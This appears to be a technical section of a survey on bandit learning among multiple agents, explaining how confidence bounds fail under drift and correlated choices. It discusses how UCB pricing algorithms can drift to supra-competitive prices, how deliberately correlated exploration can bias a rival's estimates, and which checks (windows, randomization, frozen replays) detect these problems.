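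If both players learn without seeing each other's actions, their current strategies can also approach equilibrium, but slowly. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, proves that the duality gap shrinks like t^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, if the expected time to reach any state is bounded whatever the players do. At this rate, halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with more than 500 times as many at the best earlier rate, which was close to t^(−1/9).

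Algorithms don't need lower values when the players' interests are not opposed. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (Mu, Chen and Jia, 2026) studies many electricity users whose rewards depend on their own consumption and on total demand. Each user keeps only an upper value for each state and updates it in stages, so that it stays fixed while the user adjusts its strategy. A user can also infer total demand from the price and calculate the immediate reward each of its other actions would have given. The users learn a coarse correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. They need on the order of S × A × H⁵ / ε² episodes for an error of ε. For ten states (S), four actions (A) and 24 hourly steps (H), that is about 320 million episodes for an error of 1 in a total reward of at most 24.

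## How gap estimates go wrong among learning agents, and how to check them

The proof of the confidence radius treats an arm's rewards as fixed before the run, so the agent's choices determine only how many of them it sees. Among learning agents, the rewards depend partly on what the other agents choose during the run. The radius limits the error that chance can cause in an arm's average reward, but the other agents' choices may also make that average wrong.

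Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, study sellers whose pricing algorithms treat each price as an arm and ignore the competition. They note in the online appendix that such a seller can't distinguish random variation in demand from the effect of the rival's price. If the rival's price varied at random, it would only add noise. But a rival that learns changes its prices over time, possibly at the same moments as the seller.

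### Averages that mix old and new behaviour

Suppose an arm gives an average reward of 0.8 over its first 1,000 pulls. A partner then changes its behaviour, and the average over the next 1,000 pulls is 0.5. At round 10,000 the overall average is 0.65 and UCB1's radius is 0.096, so the interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.75 and excludes the current mean of 0.5. If the mean reward were fixed, the chance of the interval missing it like this would be at most one in a trillion.

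The average corrects itself slowly with more pulls. After N pulls in total, its error is 300/N, while the radius is about 4.3/√N. The interval covers 0.5 again only after about 2,800 further pulls in a row. If the partner changes again before then, the error may never disappear.

The gap estimate can also rank the worse arm higher. Suppose the other 8,000 pulls went to an arm with a steady mean of 0.55. When the partner changes, the steady arm becomes better by 0.05. But its upper bound is 0.60 and the other arm's lower bound is 0.66, so the pessimistic estimate puts the steady arm at least 0.067 behind. This error lasts for about 400 more pulls of the arm that got worse. An agent that drops arms with a positive estimate would drop the better arm. The plain averages in EXP3++ have the same weakness.

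A different delay occurs when an arm improves while the agent rarely tries it. In the example with arms A, B and C, an agent running UCB1 tries C about once every 270 rounds around round 10,000, and about once every 38,000 rounds around round one million. If a partner's change made C the best arm, the agent would not find out until it next tried C.

Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, simulated a change of this kind. One seller had the market to itself for 50,000 rounds, then competed with a second seller for 200,000 rounds. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. With both EXP3 and Thompson sampling, the first seller learned to charge a high price and began to cut it as soon as the rival arrived, but the two sellers had not fully reached the competitive price by the end. During the monopoly,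 the probability of trying low prices could become so small that a computer treats it as zero.

### Two sellers that always move together

An estimate can also be wrong when nothing drifts. Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price in every round, with these profits:

| Seller's price | Rival's price is high | Rival's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.6 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The low price earns more whatever the rival does, yet both sellers do better if both charge the high price.

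If both sellers run UCB1 and profits have no noise, each tries both prices once in the first two rounds. If their choices match, each records 0.6 for the high price and 0.3 for the low one. If they don't match, each records 0 for the high price and 1 for the low one. Either way, the sellers' records are identical, so they make the same choice in round 3 and in every later round. The same lock-step makes identical UCB agents collide when they compete for arms, but here it benefits the sellers.

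From then on, the high price always earns 0.6 and the low price 0.3. Neither seller again observes the reward of 1 that a lone price cut would earn. Each estimates that the low price earns 0.3 less than the high price, when it would earn 0.4 more against a rival that charges the high price. Over 10,000 rounds they choose the low price only about 156 times. Hansen and colleagues proved that the low price's share of the rounds tends to zero.

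Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, a study first presented in 2024, extend this to any two identical deterministic bandit algorithms that try each action at least once. They measure how often the rival matches the seller's choice, separately for each price. With the profits above, the high price has the better average when

0.6 × (match rate at the high price) + 0.7 × (match rate at the low price) > 1.

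When the sellers move in lock-step, the left-hand side is 1.3, which is above the threshold of 1. If the two match rates are equal, they must be above 77% for the sellers to learn the wrong ranking. If the sellers choose independently and the rival picks the high price with probability p, the match rates are p and 1 − p, so the left-hand side never exceeds 0.7 and the sellers learn the right ranking.

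Two sellers that each explore at a fixed rate ε, with separate random draws, never settle on the high price in the long run. If ε shrinks geometrically, they sometimes do. Both usually favour the low price early on, and its average profit sinks towards 0.3, the profit when both charge it. Each seller tries the high price only while exploring, and its rival is exploring that price too in about a quarter of those cases, so the high price averages about 0.15. With these profits the low price stays ahead. If two low prices paid 0.1, early competition would eventually pull the low price's average below the high price's, and both sellers would switch to the high price.

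UCB agents can both end up preferring the high price even without exact symmetry. Douglas and colleagues ran 73,000 simulated games between UCB agents with different radii, and this happened in 41.3% of them. When one seller started up to 99 rounds before the other, the share was 37.7%. Small changes in the payoffs or radii could flip the result.

### Noise, more sellers and other algorithms

Hansen and colleagues simulated a market in which a seller's demand is 0.48 − 0.9 × its own price + 0.6 × the rival's price. The competitive price is 0.40, and the price that maximizes joint profit is 0.80. Each seller ran a variant of UCB over 91 prices for two million rounds. The table shows the median final price across 500 runs.

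| Signal-to-noise ratio | Price, two UCB sellers | Runs with prices within one cent | Price, two ε-greedy sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3% | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 7% | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% | 0.41 |
| 2.5 | 0.70 | 54% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% | 0.41 |

Noise gives the sellers different records, so they no longer move in lock-step. When there is little noise, UCB sellers can raise prices nearly 90% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. The ε-greedy sellers, which priced at random in 1% of rounds, stayed close to 0.40 at every noise level.

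The demand formula explains why the price rises. If the two prices always move together, a seller's sales follow 0.48 − 0.3 × price, and profit on that curve peaks at a price of 0.80. A price rise seems to lose only a third of the sales that it would lose if the rival kept its price fixed. (Hansen and colleagues call this an overestimate of price sensitivity, but customers look less sensitive than they are.) With both prices at 0.75, each seller earns 0.191 per round. A seller that cut its price to 0.52 alone would earn 0.240, but it earns only 0.168 when both cut together, so the cut looks like a mistake.

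The evidence from real markets is weak. Hansen and colleagues examined the top two sellers of 830 products on Amazon. Products with the steadiest demand had more closely correlated prices, and their top two sellers charged more relative to other sellers. Both patterns fit the theory. But the median price correlation was 0.14 between two sellers that an earlier study had identified as using competitive pricing algorithms, compared with 0.54 between sellers it had not identified as using them. Nobody outside these firms knows which algorithms they ran.

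Bichler and colleagues tested pairs of algorithms in five duopoly settings, with ten runs of 250,000 rounds each. Prices rose well above the competitive level only when both firms used variants of UCB, either the same one or two different ones. When UCB played against a different algorithm, such as EXP3 or Thompson sampling, prices stayed close to the competitive level, as they did for other mixed pairs. The results for UCB varied widely between runs, so a firm could not have predicted its profit in advance.

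In markets with only UCB sellers, prices fell as the number of sellers grew, but with ten sellers they were still above the competitive level. In a ten-seller market that mixed UCB with EXP3, prices rose only when most of the sellers used UCB.

Part of this has been proved. A mean-based algorithm rarely picks an action whose average reward, measured over all past rounds against what the rivals actually did, is clearly below another's. Some versions of EXP3 qualify. Bichler and colleagues prove that sellers using mean-based algorithms end up at or next to the competitive price in three standard models of demand. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, assume only that the agent almost never plays an action that another action would have beaten in nearly every past round, which is a weaker condition. In a duopoly with a common model of demand, sellers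 that meet it end up close to the competitive price.

UCB fails this condition in the prisoner's dilemma above. The low price would have earned more in every round, but the agent charges the high price about 98% of the time, and each time its regret against always charging the low price is 0.4. The UCB guarantee doesn't rule this out because it covers only rewards with fixed means. Low regret in the adversarial sense would rule out charging the high price this often here, but it doesn't rule out high prices in every market. Nisan and Zerah construct sellers with low external regret that reach arbitrarily high prices when customers have no alternative to buying.

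### Whether this is collusion

Economists disagree about what to call these outcomes. Under Joseph Harrington's 2018 definition, which Bichler and colleagues quote, collusion requires strategies that reward a firm for keeping prices high and punish it for cutting them. Bandit sellers have no such strategies. They don't observe each other's prices, and in the example each is passing up a 26% gain because of a bad estimate. Ibrahim Abada and colleagues reply that the high price harms customers, whatever produced it.

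Douglas and colleagues call these outcomes "seemingly collusive" because they arise without evidence that the firms coordinated. Courts in US antitrust cases often look for such evidence, including communication or conduct that makes no sense without an agreement. Douglas and colleagues also point out that banning algorithms that react to rivals' prices would not prevent these outcomes, and that one vendor could cause them by accident by selling the same algorithm to several competitors.

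Firms may not correct a pricing algorithm's error even after they discover it. Hansen and colleagues suggest that sellers may jointly gain from being "willfully misspecified", since both earn more than they would in competition. It is difficult to tell a firm that keeps an algorithm because its error is profitable from one that never noticed the error.

### When exploration is not independent

Random exploration protects the estimates only if it continues and each agent's draws are independent of the others' choices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies firms that explore independently at the start and then stop. Each firm fits a demand curve to its own prices and sales, charges the price that looks best, and refits after every round.

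Suppose all the firms start with prices below the competitive level, and then each raises its price above its own past average at the same time. Because the prices in the data are now correlated, demand looks less sensitive to price than it is, and the firms raise prices further. Baek and colleagues prove that this correlation persists. If all firms explore around the same average price and that average is below the competitive price or above the monopoly price, prices approach the monopoly level in long runs with little exploration noise. If the average lies between the two, prices stay near it. Simulations based on the Boston rental market gave prices above the competitive level for a wide range of starting conditions. Two related analyses from 2026, which Baek and colleagues cite, find that prices approach the competitive level if the firms keep making small independent price changes.

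A rival can also correlate its exploration with an agent's on purpose. Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026), in *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, study two players who choose numbers instead of arms. In the simplest case, a player shifts its action by a small amount δ in a random direction u, either +1 or −1, observes the cost and uses

cost × u / δ

as an estimate of how fast its cost rises with its action. If the other player's random shifts are independent, they average out. Suppose instead that the other player gets a noisy signal of u and adds a multiple of it to its own action. The average of the estimate is then approximately

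own slope + ρ × slope of the same cost in the other player's action,

where ρ measures how strongly the shifts move together. Making δ smaller or the run longer doesn't remove the second term.

Tang and colleagues prove that the players still converge at the best possible rate, but to a different point. In their example, two players divide demand between two shared resources, and one of them, the deceiver, sees a noisy version of the other's random shift in 75% of rounds. The deceiver's long-run cost falls by about 1.15, from −8.1 to −9.3, and the victim's rises by about 0.8.

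The formula implies that a shared random seed could accidentally cause similar harm. If two sellers use this method and draw identical shifts, ρ is 1, and each estimates how its profit changes when both prices move together. In the market that Hansen and colleagues simulated, that estimate would lead both to the monopoly price of 0.80.

### Comparing recent and old averages

An agent can check for drift without extra pulls by splitting an arm's rewards into an early and a late part and comparing their averages. In the first example, the old average is 0.8 and the recent one is 0.5. If each average has a confidence interval with UCB1's radius, the intervals stop overlapping after about 680 pulls under the new behaviour. A threshold of three standard errors would need only about 26 pulls, but an agent that repeats such a test after every pull will eventually raise a false alarm.

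The test detects nothing in an arm the agent has stopped pulling. It also misses lock-step, because the two sellers' averages settle at 0.6 and 0.3.

### Sliding windows and wider radii

An agent that expects drift can compute its bounds from recent data only. A window of the last 500 pulls gives an interval of 0.5 ± 0.19 for the drifting arm, which contains the current mean. But the radius never shrinks further, so the agent can't confirm a small gap and has to keep exploring. For arms A, B and C, the pull-count equation with a window of 2,000 rounds predicts a regret of about 370 per 10,000 rounds. Over a million rounds that is about 37,000, compared with 338 for UCB without a window.

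*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) reports this drawback in a pricing game. When a UCB agent's pull counts were capped at 5,000 for each combination of state and price, much as a sliding window would cap them, the agent explored too much and usually did worse than the alternatives.

The agent can instead keep all its data and widen the radius. If no mean moves by more than B in total, every past mean is within B of the present one, so adding B to Hoeffding's radius is enough. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) adds 3B to a radius based on the observed variance, and the resulting interval also covers all future means. For the drifting arm, B is 0.3, and even adding only B gives an interval from 0.25 to 1, which is valid but nearly useless.

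Zhang also gives the lowest regret any algorithm can guarantee when it knows B, up to constants and a logarithm. For three arms and 10,000 rounds with the noisiest possible rewards, the formula gives about 90 without drift and about 420 with B = 0.3. Even without noise, the agent has to keep checking arms that may have improved. If the agent doesn't know B, its regret is higher, by a factor of order (T/K)^(1/4) in the worst case. Zhang's guarantee assumes the environment fixes its rewards before the run, so it doesn't cover a partner that reacts to the agent.

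### Randomizing some choices

Private random choices prevent agents from moving in lock-step and also make it possible to detect when they do. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each seller picks a price at random in 2% of rounds. Each seller then tries the low price at random about 100 times in 10,000 rounds, and earns close to 1 on average in those rounds if its rival mostly charges the high price. If the seller averages these rounds separately, it can compare the result with the 0.3 it earns when both sellers cut prices together. The difference shows that the rival's choices were moving with its own.

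Exploring at a fixed rate makes regret grow linearly, by about 13 per 10,000 rounds for arms A, B and C with 1% random pulls. The agents' choices must also be uncorrelated. Douglas and colleagues give an example in which both sellers choose the high price with probability 0.99 in even rounds and 0.51 in odd ones. Their draws are independent, but the shared schedule makes their choices correlated. If each seller earns 0.9 when both prices are high and 0.1 when both are low, the high price averages 0.74 and the low price 0.57, although a seller always earns more by cutting its price while the other's stays the same.

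When a rival may be watching, the agent should also hide its draws. In the simulations by Tang and colleagues, the bias disappeared if the leaked signal arrived one round late, or if the victim secretly flipped the sign of its shift half the time or drew a new shift after the leak.

A platform or other outside observer with both sellers' records can compute the match rates directly. Douglas and colleagues prove that neither seller can rank the high price first if their two sequences of choices are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. A positive correlation is only a warning, since both sellers may be responding to the same change in demand.

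### Counting failures in simulation

A designer who can simulate all the agents knows each arm's true mean in every round, given what the others are doing, and can count how often the intervals miss it. UCB1's bounds should practically never fail at round 10,000, so even a handful of failures in 1,000 runs means an assumption is wrong. For the drifting arm, the interval misses the current mean for almost 3,800 pulls in a row. For the two sellers in lock-step, the interval for the low price has an upper end of only about 0.64 at round 10,000, though a seller who cut its price alone would earn 1.

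This check catches both drift and correlated choices, but it requires a believable model of the other agents. The check is also limited by the number of runs. If 1,000 independent runs produce no failure at a given round, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Bichler and colleagues also found large differences between runs of the same UCB market.

### Replaying with one agent frozen

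If the designer can copy the agents, a more direct test is to hold one agent's behaviour fixed while the other keeps learning. Each arm then has a fixed mean, so the ordinary bounds apply again. If the new gap estimates differ from the old ones by more than the confidence radii allow, the partner's learning had affected the old estimates. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that starts afresh against a rival fixed at the high price finds at once that it earns more by cutting its own price, and it charges the high price only about 94 times in 10,000 rounds.

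Old records can't replace this test because they contain almost no rounds in which only one seller moved. The designer needs a separate run for each agent, and with many agents must freeze them one at a time to find out whose learning matters.

Freezing the partner also prevents it from responding. In the market with prices at 0.75, the test correctly shows that cutting to 0.52 would raise a seller's profit from 0.191 to 0.240 if the rival stayed at 0.75. But if the real rival then cut its price too, both could end up at 0.40, earning 0.144 each.
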